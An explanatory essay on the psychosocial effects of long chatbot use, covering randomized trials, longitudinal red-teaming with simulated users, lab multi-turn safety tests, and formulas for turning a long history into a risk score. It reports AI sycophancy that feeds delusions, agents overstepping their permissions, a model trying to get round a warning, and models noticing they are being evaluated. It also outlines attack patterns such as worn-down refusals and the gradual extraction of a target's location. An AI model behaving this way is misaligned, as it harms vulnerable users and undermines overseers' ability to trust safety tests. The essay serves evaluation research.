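When researchers assign a treatment at random, who receives it doesn't depend on how distressed people already were, so later differences between groups can show cause. This applies only to what the researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a trial by OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user.

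Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much the AI agreed with the user. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid existing users to stop using AI.

| Trial | People | Length | Assigned at random | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
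| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Text or one of two voices; free, personal or impersonal topics | No significant effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Five levels of relationship-seeking; emotional or political topics; memory or none | More attachment with relationship-seeking AI, no benefit to emotional or social health |
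| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI | Satisfaction with real social contact 5.51 out of 7 with sycophantic AI, 5.70 with neutral AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks, then a later survey | 14 days without AI assistants, or one day | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after the longer break |

The OpenAI–MIT trial provides the least evidence about long use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and there was no group without a chatbot. In the March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users ended up less lonely than text users, but this effect no longer appears in the revised abstract. The link between heavier use and worse outcomes remains, but as in a survey, it doesn't establish that heavier use caused those outcomes. The final sample of 981 people excludes anyone who dropped out.

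Kirk and colleagues distinguished liking an AI from wanting more of it. Participants talked for five to ten minutes every weekday with a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. The researchers added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations to make it warmer (relationship-seeking) or colder (relationship-avoiding). In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose over the month, and averaged six points higher with the relationship-seeking versions.

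Of the 1,996 people who began the conversations, 91.2% finished, and drop-out didn't differ between groups, so selective drop-out is an unlikely explanation. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, close to the level that Kirk and colleagues found in the typical model of 2025.

Memory had little effect on the users in this trial. Half of them talked to an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed that it remembered them and found it slightly more like a friend, but no more engaging, and the memory did not affect their emotional or social health. Memory can therefore change an assistant's replies considerably, as in the tests with stored beliefs, without measurably affecting its users on average within a month.

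A person can also change when the assistant remembers nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues wiped the chat history after every conversation, yet users of the sycophantic version still felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. They were less satisfied with other people but spent no less time with them. The AI seems to have changed how users felt about being with others before it changed how much time they spent with them, though three weeks may be too short for the second change to appear.

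Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of the amount of use. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it most often for productivity. One group then stopped for two weeks, while a browser extension blocked AI sites. They saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. Their general well-being didn't change. Two weeks after the break ended, their loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower than in the group that hadn't stopped.

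People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but the benefit didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. This is one of the few pieces of experimental evidence that the length of a relationship may matter separately from its intensity. The evidence is tentative because the researchers couldn't assign how long people had held their accounts, and early adopters may differ from newer users in other ways.

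Drop-out is a bigger concern here, since 26% of the one-day group did not finish, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the extra people who left the one-day group had been doing well, their absence would exaggerate the effect. To explain the whole effect, their loneliness would need to have fallen about three-quarters of a standard deviation more than that of the people who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of the effect. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected to feel better.

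Studies have also found benefits. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by De Freitas and others in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as contact with another person did. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better straight after talking to the warmer versions, but this effect faded over the month. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a conversation can make a lonely evening easier while a habit of asking the assistant first gradually removes reasons to call a friend.

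### The few people behind an average

The average effects in these trials are small, but a small average can hide serious harm to a minority. In the comparison of warm and cold versions by Kirk and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. If the warm versions lowered emotional health by one standard deviation in 5% of users and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by 0.05, which is still within the interval. The average could even rise if the other 95% improved slightly.

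Rare disasters are even harder to detect. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, and people pressed it only for technical faults. Even if that means nobody among the roughly 2,000 participants was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670 over the month. With 100 million users, that rate would mean about 150,000 people seriously harmed. A rate a hundred times lower would still mean about 1,500, and a trial of this size would almost certainly include none of them.

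Studies so far disagree on which signs could identify vulnerable users in advance. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. In a survey of older adults in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, using AI for company was associated with less loneliness, especially among those with few human connections. Among these AI users, however, the more emotionally dependent people were lonelier.

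Having few friends is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, since it may be common both among the people who gain most and among those who lose most. Dependence looks more informative, and Fang and colleagues found more of it among people who trusted the chatbot more. These are all associations, though, and Li and colleagues add that comparing many subgroups can produce unreliable findings unless the comparisons are well designed.

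A better way to find people who are deteriorating is to compare each person with their own past. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, explains a model built for this purpose, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It splits each measurement of person *i* at survey *t* into three parts,

x_it = μ_t + a_i + w_it.

Here μ_t is the average of everyone at that survey, a_i is the person's lasting difference from the average, and w_it is how far the person is from their own usual level at that moment. The model applies this split to both loneliness (L) and chatbot use (U), and then relates the temporary parts across surveys:

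w^L_it = α·w^L_i,t−1 + β·w^U_i,t−1 + error

w^U_it = γ·w^U_i,t−1 + δ·w^L_i,t−1 + error

A positive β means that when people use the chatbot more than they usually do, they tend to be lonelier than usual at the next survey. A positive δ means that when people are lonelier than usual, they tend to use the chatbot more than usual afterwards. Someone who has always been lonely and a heavy user contributes to neither, because a_i absorbs the lasting difference. This removes a major source of confounding, but a divorce between two surveys could still change both loneliness and use. β is also an average, so it can hide a minority of users whose pattern differs, just as the trial averages can.

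The model also needs at least three surveys, and even three may not be enough. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times, but the model failed to reach a stable solution. The study instead used a simpler model that doesn't separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. In that analysis, support from AI predicted less loneliness at a later survey, but it also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness.

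Kirk and colleagues also estimated a separate path for every participant. Over the month, 45% came to both like and want the AI more, 18% declined in both, and 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. The warm versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people compared with the cold ones, a difference of about four percentage points, so most people with the pattern would probably have shown it with a cold AI too. Among people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm version, there was one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who discussed politics with a cold version. The pattern comes from trends in questionnaire answers over four weeks and is not a clinical diagnosis.

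Chat logs allow the same comparison. Nora's repeated question in April would not stand out among people who write to an assistant every night, but it is a clear change from her own messages in March. The method works less well for someone already in crisis at the first session, because their baseline was set during the crisis.

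## How can a relationship of months be tested before release?

Chat logs and trials show what happened to people who already had the assistant. To find slow failures before release, testers have to create a long conversation history and watch what the assistant does with it. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and longitudinal red-teaming does this over many sessions.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues on clinical grounds for testing how an assistant behaves over a long relationship. Most mental health tests score the assistant at an end point, after a script of one or a few turns. Morrin compares this to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice, because a user who writes a crisis message may have been sleeping badly and avoiding friends for weeks. Tests with several turns commonly stop at five, but harmful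 conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

Morrin wants testers to score whole dialogues turn by turn, report when warning signs first appear, and check short tests against long ones. Two people in very different states of mind can produce much the same transcript, so researchers should also ask participants how certain they feel after a conversation, how strongly they want to continue and how they slept that night.

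The article is a viewpoint and reports no new experiment, but one of its examples supports its argument well. In October 2025, OpenAI published a graph from a 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. A test that stopped after a few turns would probably have missed much of this difference. Morrin still rightly considers end-point tests essential for acute hazards, because a model that gives a suicidal person dangerous instructions has failed regardless of the earlier conversation.

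### Four ways to produce a long history

The easiest way is to take a recorded history and send the user's messages to the new model in their original order. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), a test of memory designs, does this with simulated scenarios, replaying the same events and user messages under every design so that only the handling of memory differs. But a recorded user can't react to the new model's replies. If a new assistant talks Nora out of looking for her former partner in April, the recorded Nora will still ask about his gym in May. *AMemGym* (2026), another memory test, argues that fixed histories give biased results for assistants that would have steered the conversation differently, and that developers who rely on them may improve the wrong thing.

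Testers can also start the model in the middle of a conversation that has already gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes test conversations that are typically very long and contain undesired replies from past models. The new model has to recover, which is hard if models tend to continue the pattern in their context, as Chen's lock-in experiment suggests. On the mental health cases, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant gave an acceptable reply 25% of the time and the October version 94%. These tests don't measure how often a model would get into a bad conversation in the first place. They also use earlier models' mistakes, which may differ from the new model's own.

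Testers can have another language model play the user and react to what the assistant does. If the assistant suggests that Nora call her sister, the simulated Nora can agree, refuse or change the subject, and the next session follows from that. Testers can simulate three months in hours and repeat the simulation many times with the same user. The reliability of the results depends on how realistic the simulation is.

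Human testers have real moods, breaks between conversations and other people in their lives, but testing a months-long relationship with them takes months. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's everyday model in May, June and August 2026, so a three-month test that began in May would have produced results for a model that most users no longer had. Researchers also can't ethically let a vulnerable person drift towards a crisis to see how the assistant responds. They can hire actors, as medical schools do to assess trainee doctors, but an actor who plays an isolated person doesn't become isolated. Human testers are therefore most useful for studying milder outcomes and for checking whether failures found in simulation also occur in the finished product.

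### Thirty kinds of user, ten turns each

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, used simulated users to track risk within a conversation. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking confirmation of a belief or permission for a risky action, to create 30 kinds of user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played them all. Each kind talked to each of nine models three times, for 810 conversations of at most ten turns. The simulated users were not allowed to ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A judge model scored every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including overall "concerning behavior".

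On average, concerning behaviour rose over the turns, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. The score in each conversation followed one of four patterns. It stayed low throughout, climbed gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall scores and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for the Grok models.

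Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the rise to a loop in which ordinary support reinforces a particular illness. Reassurance about germs calms most people, but someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder may feel brief relief and then ask again, and the repeated reassurance maintains the compulsion. They also argue that reducing one kind of harm can increase another, though their analysis suggests that this trade-off is a secondary effect. A single scale from good care to harmful behaviour accounted for 62% of the variation across the 13 measures. A second scale, which separated dependence and reassurance from harm to others and stigma, accounted for a further 8.5%.

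The study doesn't show that length caused the rise. The simulated users pushed towards a failure, and the study had no harmless users with equally long conversations for comparison. The model playing the user could also end a conversation once it judged that the assistant had broken a rule, so the worst conversations may have ended early, leaving milder ones in the averages for later turns. The results support scoring each turn, but they can't show what happens over months because every conversation was a single session.

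### The same model in two places

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested models through the ChatGPT website, the product people actually use, as well as through the API. Most researchers use the API, an interface that lets software send messages to a model directly. The team ran 14 conversation openings, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both routes, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. An open model, Kimi K2, played the user. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two of them rated each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

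Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as on the website, and it referred the user to outside help about one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website, though the gap was smaller. A tester therefore can't apply one standard correction to API results. The cause of these differences is uncertain, because a product can add instructions, filters and a router that sends sensitive messages to a different model.

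On the website, the two models referred the user to help about equally often. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent towards the end. Counting referrals only over the whole conversation would have hidden the decline in GPT-4o's.

Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, a benchmark recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from GPT-5 through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model on the same 14 openings in October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. Any long test needs to record the date and model version, and to repeat some early probes at the end in case the model has changed.

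The small differences mean little because there were only 14 conversations per version and agreement between the raters was moderate (a correlation of 0.41). The largest differences are harder to dismiss, though the fortyfold ratio is imprecise because it compares a fairly common event with a very rare one. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting another, so they did not test memory.

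### What the laboratories test

OpenAI and Anthropic now test conversations with many turns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results with simulated users that react to the model and deliberately make the conversation difficult. The result is the share of the assistant's messages that follow policy, whereas OpenAI's standard tests score only the final reply.

The two methods produced different results for self-harm. On the standard test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934, nearly the same as its predecessor's 0.937. With simulated users, the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, which means the share of unacceptable messages tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. A developer using only the standard test would have missed this statistically significant drop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no significant change on the simulated-user tests for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna compared with their GPT-5.6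 counterparts.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for the older Opus 4.1. According to Morrin, these conversations appear to have had 15 turns, and Anthropic gave only overall scores, so readers can't tell whether the failures came early or late. In a separate stress test, Anthropic has Claude continue real conversations that have already drifted in a concerning direction. Anthropic found that the more recent Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models. In an outside assessment of chatbots for teenagers, the non-profit Common Sense Media (2025) warned that strong single-turn results were masking failures over several turns.

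Tests that span more than one session are harder to find. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which typically no single message reveals that the user may mean harm. It also ran these tests with "safety context" from other conversations, and reports significant gains on every set. That version tests only the memory reserved for safety, and OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of earlier conversations or the time between them.

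Another OpenAI test involves a growing history but no troubled user. It tests "dots", agents that keep working for a user across email, chat and other apps. An agent completes a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. What the agent is allowed to do often changes along the way without the user saying so. The agent overstepped its limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, and in a typical case the agent carried information from one task into an unrelated one.

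Part of that increase comes from the long version giving more chances to fail. If every task had the same independent risk, the short version's 8.6% rate over seven tasks would rise to about 14% over the long version's twelve. The observed rate of 19.7% is higher, so the accumulated history may have made each task riskier, though chance could explain the gap if there were few runs.

OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra time budgets of up to a simulated year, with a clock and the ability to wait. The model tried to get around a warning in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute budget and 15.0% with a one-year budget. OpenAI cautions that the model may have done less in the longest setting. Moving the clock forward doesn't give an assistant a year of memories, so neither this test nor the one with dots shows what happens when memories of one person build up over months.

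### A three-month test, step by step

The best starting point is the work of Min and colleagues, who simulated 60-session relationships with a crisis halfway through. They also ran simulations without a crisis, and compared replies after a crisis with those from calm stretches of the same relationship. After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice came too early for the user's state, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches. Without the calm stretches for comparison, the early advice could have been the assistant's usual behavior.

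A developer could, for example, test whether three months of history make an assistant more likely to help someone track down a person who doesn't want to be found.

1. **Define the failure.** Before the first run, the testers write down what counts, for example a reply that helps the user locate or approach a former partner after the history has shown a fixation on him. They also list what a good reply should contain, because Min and colleagues found far more omissions than harmful advice.
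2. **Build 300 profiles.** Each comes from a different person who has agreed to donate their chat history, and includes their work, interests and way of writing. Min and colleagues used 22 such histories, so this would take a much larger recruitment effort.
3. **Give every profile a harmless twin.** In one version the user escalates as Nora does. In the other, the same person has the same dispute but hands it to a lawyer in April and goes back to choir. Both versions have equally many sessions and turns, and both ask about the gym in May.
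4. **Schedule the sessions.** Fifty sessions spread over 90 days, with several on bad evenings and none during a ten-day holiday. About 35 concern unrelated things such as recipes and tax. The software's clock moves too, so that overnight summaries and expiry dates take effect.
5. **Run both versions with memory on and with memory off.** This makes four relationships per profile, or 1,200 in all. The simulated user reacts to the assistant in each of them.
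6. **Send fixed probes.** Before the first session and after every tenth, the testers send the same short set of messages to a copy of the assistant with its memory frozen, as in the office experiments. One has both an innocent and a harmful use, one mentions low mood, and one is an everyday request. They send each probe five times, because replies vary by chance.
7. **Score without knowing the condition.** Judges rate every turn and every probe without being told whether memory was on, and people check a sample of the ratings. When scoring replies to the harmless twin, the judges also count needless refusals and suspicion.
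8. **Stop at session 50.** A relationship continues even after a failure, because a later reply may put it right. The testers record when the first failure happened, so that they can later estimate how long an assistant typically lasts before failing.

Each comparison between the four relationships answers a different question.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Escalating user, memory on or off | Whether memory makes harmful help more or less likely |
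| Escalating user or harmless twin, memory on | Whether the assistant notices the escalation, with length and subject held constant |
| Harmless twin, memory on or off | Whether memory makes the assistant needlessly suspicious |
| Harmless twin, probes at session 0 or 50 | Whether an ordinary history weakens or strengthens safeguards |

The live runs with memory on and off will diverge, because a different reply in March changes what the user says in April. Comparing them shows the total effect of memory, including its effect on the user's behaviour. To isolate memory's effect on a single reply, the testers can also send each probe to a copy of the assistant without memory.

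*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of how assistants update what they know about a user, shows that much of this is practical. Its simulator produces sessions covering weeks to months, up to 1,991 per invented person. Some sessions leave the memory unchanged, as a casual conversation might. The simulator also records the full memory before and after every session, so a tester can trace a bad reply to the stored entry behind it.

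The escalation should vary between simulated users. After the crisis, Min and colleagues had some simulated users recover steadily, while others got stuck, wavered between hope and despair, or claimed to be fine when they weren't. When the user was stuck, 18% of the assistant's advice-giving turns came too early, compared with 10% during a steady recovery. Testing only one path would have missed this difference. In the tracking test, some users should calm down by themselves. Others should never mention their anger again after April, to test whether the assistant relies on reminders.

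### How many relationships are enough?

If *n* independent relationships produce no failure, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives roughly p = 3/n. After 300 relationships without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%. To show that fewer than one relationship in 10,000 fails, the testers would need about 30,000 without a single failure.

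The word "independent" matters a great deal. Min and colleagues ran 14,256 simulations, but all of them came from 22 people, each of whom supplied 648 variants with different tones, crises and so on. If *m* runs share one person and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1, the number of independent runs that they are worth is about

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ].

Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 14,256 runs provide about as much information as 217 independent runs. At ρ = 1 they would provide only as much as 22, and 22 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 13%. Min and colleagues accounted for this by pooling each person's results before comparing conditions. For the same reason, the plan above uses 300 different people rather than ten people with 30 runs each, and doesn't count repeated probes as extra relationships.

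The testers also have to set the rule for ending the whole test before it begins. Suppose they see one failure in 300 and decide to continue to 473, where a single failure in total would still meet the standard for a rate of at most 1%. An assistant whose true rate is 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%. The testers can plan for 300 with no failures or for 473 with at most one, but they have to choose before seeing any results.

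Comparing conditions takes large samples too. With 300 relationships in each condition, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to about 11%. Matching the profiles should make the test somewhat more sensitive, but it would probably still miss a rise from 5% to 6%.

Testers can save effort by concentrating on the users most likely to reveal a failure. If one user in 1,000 escalates as Nora does, and the assistant fails in no more than 1% of relationships with such users, those failures add at most one per 100,000 users overall. To calculate this limit, testers need a reliable estimate of how common such users are and simulated users who resemble them. The limit does not cover failures that affect kinds of people nobody thought to simulate.

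Finding 30,000 convincingly different people to simulate would be far harder than getting the computing power to simulate them. At fifty sessions per relationship, the test would need 1.5 million sessions. That is less than twice the roughly 855,000 that Min and colleagues simulated, although they used much smaller models than the leading commercial ones.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

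The largest direct comparison of simulated and real users suggests that the simulated ones are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people work through 165 tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated users cooperated too readily, wrote too much alike, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people, and got more favourable ratings.

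These were practical tasks, but the same bias could hide danger in a long relationship. If a simulated Nora accepts the first suggestion to ring her sister, the assistant looks effective, but the real Nora might say she has already tried, or stop replying. Simulators instructed to provoke failures have the opposite fault, because they push harder and more consistently than most users. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

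Judging simulated messages one at a time can miss such differences. Min and colleagues gave three reviewers an unlabelled mix of real and simulated messages, and the reviewers judged 88% of each kind faithful to the person described. This suggests the simulated messages were realistic in style, but a simulator could pass this test even if it wrote the same believable message far too often. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) therefore compares whole sets of dialogues. It gives simulated users the same tasks as the people in about 1,000 real conversations and looks for patterns that separate the two groups. It found that simulators struggled with some behaviour specific to particular subjects, so a simulator that works for travel planning may still be poor at simulating conversations about grief.

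Long simulations can also become unrealistic. In one conversation run by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and finally at the hospital, while apparently still chatting with ChatGPT in real time. ChatGPT responded positively and didn't seem to detect the inconsistency. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such problems by tracking both the simulated person's changing state and a shared world in which actions have delayed consequences. They also check whether events develop coherently and whether a simulated life keeps developing at all.

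To check a simulator of months-long relationships, testers could hide the second half of each donated history and have the simulator continue from the first. They would compare the real and simulated halves on measures such as the gaps between sessions, how often the user returns to a subject, and whether the user follows advice. If a simple program can reliably tell the two apart, the simulation is still unrealistic in some way. This comparison can't validate how the simulator handles the most important cases, because few donated histories will contain a crisis or a plan to hurt somebody. Min and colleagues conclude that simulation is better for finding out what an AI system would do than what a person would do.

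Models can also be checked in live use, where OpenAI's results sometimes disagree with its tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the seeded test of emotional reliance, but OpenAI measured a clear improvement when real users tried it. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm with simulated users, but the decline did not appear in live trials. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, but the tests also concentrate on the worst cases, which are rare in live use. To tell a rate of one bad conversation in 100,000 from two in 100,000, OpenAI would need about 2.4 million conversations with each model. A small live trial that finds no increase is therefore weak grounds for ignoring a failed test.

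The assistant may also notice that it is being tested. When OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo real coding tasks from its own staff, the model's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation in 8.8% of runs, compared with 0.75% in the original work. An assistant that recognises a simulated Nora might treat her more carefully than the real one. Testers can check for this by reading the model's reasoning, where available, and by running the same probes on copies of real users' histories, with the users' consent. If the assistant is noticeably safer with the simulated users, the failure rate from the simulation is probably too low.

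## How is a long history turned into a risk score?

Six hundred turns are too many for anyone to take in at once, whether Nora is real or simulated. To compare two users, or to notice that one of them is getting worse, an evaluator has to reduce the record to a few numbers. Usually a judge first scores small pieces of the history, such as turns, sessions or weeks, and a formula then combines the scores.

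A risk score is rarely a probability. A score of 0.6 would mean a 60% chance of harm only if about 60% of users with that score went on to suffer or cause it. The developers of the scoring systems described below did not follow users to check this, so their scores can rank histories but can't give the probability of a specific harm. Li and colleagues also warn that no single score can settle every question about a user's interests, and that an automated label is not a diagnosis.

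### Twelve weeks, summarised in different ways

Suppose that a judge scores each of Nora's twelve weeks from 0 to 10 for signs that she may hurt her former partner:

1, 1, 8, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4.

In week 3 she loses a court hearing, writes one furious message about him, and calms down by morning. From week 7 she slowly gets worse.

| Summary | Week 2 | Week 3 (bad day) | Week 6 (calm) | Week 12 (slow rise) |
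|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score so far | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | 13 | 31 |
| Trend over the last six weeks, in points per week | 0 | +3.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Total that fades by 20% a week | 1.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Running excess over 1.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 |

The worst score rises to 8 on the bad day itself. That is right for some harms, since a message about a plan for tonight needs a response however calm the other weeks were. But the score then stays at 8 permanently, and it doesn't show the rise from 1 to 4.

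The average also misses the slow rise, since it is lower in week 12 than in week 3. As the history grows, each new score changes the average less. After a year at 1, four weeks at 4 would raise it only from 1.0 to 1.2. The average does better in short conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the average turn score and a separate score for the whole conversation, in simulated chats of at most ten turns.

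Giving recent weeks more weight helps less than one might expect. If each week counts 20% less than the one after it, Nora's average is 3.9 in week 3 and 3.0 in week 12. The underlying problem, as Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*, is that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it. Whether four turns or four hundred each score 0.5, the average is 0.5, so an alarm set at 0.7 never goes off. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for scoring dialogue quality, therefore adds a measure of trend to its recency-weighted average.

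A plain total does accumulate, but it accumulates for everyone. A user who scores 1 every week reaches Nora's 31 after 31 uneventful weeks, so the total partly measures how long someone has used the assistant. Letting old events fade solves this. If *s* is the week's score, the fading total is

F_t = s_t + 0.8 · F_{t−1},

and a user who scores 1 every week levels off at 5. Nora's reaches 9.4 on the bad day and 14.0 at the end, so the slow rise counts for more. This depends on the rate of fading, however. If half the total faded each week, the figures would be 8.8 and 7.4, and the bad day would look worse than the slow rise. A suicidal crisis can peak within days while a fixation builds up over months, so one rate is unlikely to suit both.

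The bad day inflates the trend most at first, because three weeks are too few to fit a line to. Later, it makes the rise look smaller. A line through all twelve weeks climbs by 0.14 points a week, but it would climb by 0.31 if week 3 had been ordinary. The Mann–Kendall test is less sensitive to outliers because it compares every pair of weeks and counts only whether the later one scored higher or lower. In Nora's series, the later week scored higher in 44 pairs, lower in 9 and the same in 13. These counts would not change if the 8 were a 10.

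*Beyond Her* (2026) applied this test to 14 days of depression scores from people who used role-play companions, and found that the scores changed differently in four groups with different psychological profiles. Mood improved within the day in every group, but the three vulnerable groups also had periods of decline during the week. The direction of a trend can therefore depend on the period measured. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that trends over many sessions give a fuller picture of high-risk behaviour than single sessions do. But a trend alone isn't enough, because a user who scores 7 every week has no trend.

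The last row of the table comes from quality control, where engineers call it a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + s_t − k).

Only the part of a score above the reference level *k* adds to the sum, and calm weeks bring the sum back towards zero. Here *k* is 1.5, slightly above Nora's usual 1, so the formula compares her with her own past. A sensible system would use a running sum like this to detect slow changes and the worst recent message to detect emergencies, because no single measure in the table detects both well.

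Corll combines the two ideas in one formula. It starts from the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that match a suspicious pattern, plus bonuses, for example when several kinds of pattern appear. Four turns at 0.5 now score 0.95. In a test on short conversations, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations. But those attacks were artificial sequences of known suspicious phrases. In two other datasets, where attackers used innocent language, the formula caught none. It would also fail on long histories, where a few matching turns are a tiny share of the total. If nine of Nora's six hundred turns matched a pattern, that share would add only 0.007 to her score.

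### Three signals that exist only across turns

All these formulas depend on the individual pieces having informative scores, and Nora's three questions in May don't have them. Mishra and colleagues therefore measure three properties that a single turn doesn't have.

The first is drift from the opening topic. A program turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. If e₀ represents the user's stated purpose and e_t a summary of the conversation at turn *t*, the drift is

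S₁(t) = 1 − (e₀ · e_t) / (‖e₀‖ ‖e_t‖).

It is 0 when the two point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The second signal is the accumulation of sensitive information. The program lists every person, organisation or place *k* in the assistant's replies and records which of its attributes they have revealed. Each attribute has a weight, from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones. With w_k for the sum of the revealed weights, w_k^max for the largest possible sum and a_k for the share of attributes revealed, the signal is

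S₂(t) = Σ_k w_k · a_k² / Σ_k w_k^max.

Squaring makes the last details count more than the first. For example, suppose the six attributes of Nora's former partner are weighted 0.05 each for name, employer and job, 0.20 for schedule, and 0.35 each for location and contact details. Once the replies contain his name and schedule, S₂ is 0.03. Adding his location raises it to 0.14, and adding his contact details raises it to 0.40.

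The third signal is growing compliance. Let r_i be 1 if reply *i* contains a refusal or a hedge, and 0 otherwise. The program fits a line to these values over a recent window, six turns by default, and reverses the sign:

S₃(t) = −slope(r_{t−w}, …, r_t).

If refusals become rarer, S₃ is positive. The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum, after rescaling S₁ and S₃ to lie between 0 and 1:

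CRA(t) = 0.35 · S̃₁(t) + 0.45 · S₂(t) + 0.20 · S̃₃(t).

The highest value reached is the session's score.

This simple fusion hardly worked. On a test set of 240 artificial eight-turn sessions, its AUROC (ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing) was about 0.60. It did very well on split-up requests and on users who wore down refusals, but in the privacy cases it usually scored harmless sessions as riskier than harmful ones, with an AUROC of 0.16. The harmless privacy sessions were about people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the program detected more names and places in them than in the sessions about fictional targets. The third signal is also weak because it detects refusals by keyword. Its labels agreed with those of a guard model, a language model built to spot unsafe content, in only 11.5% of 200 samples.

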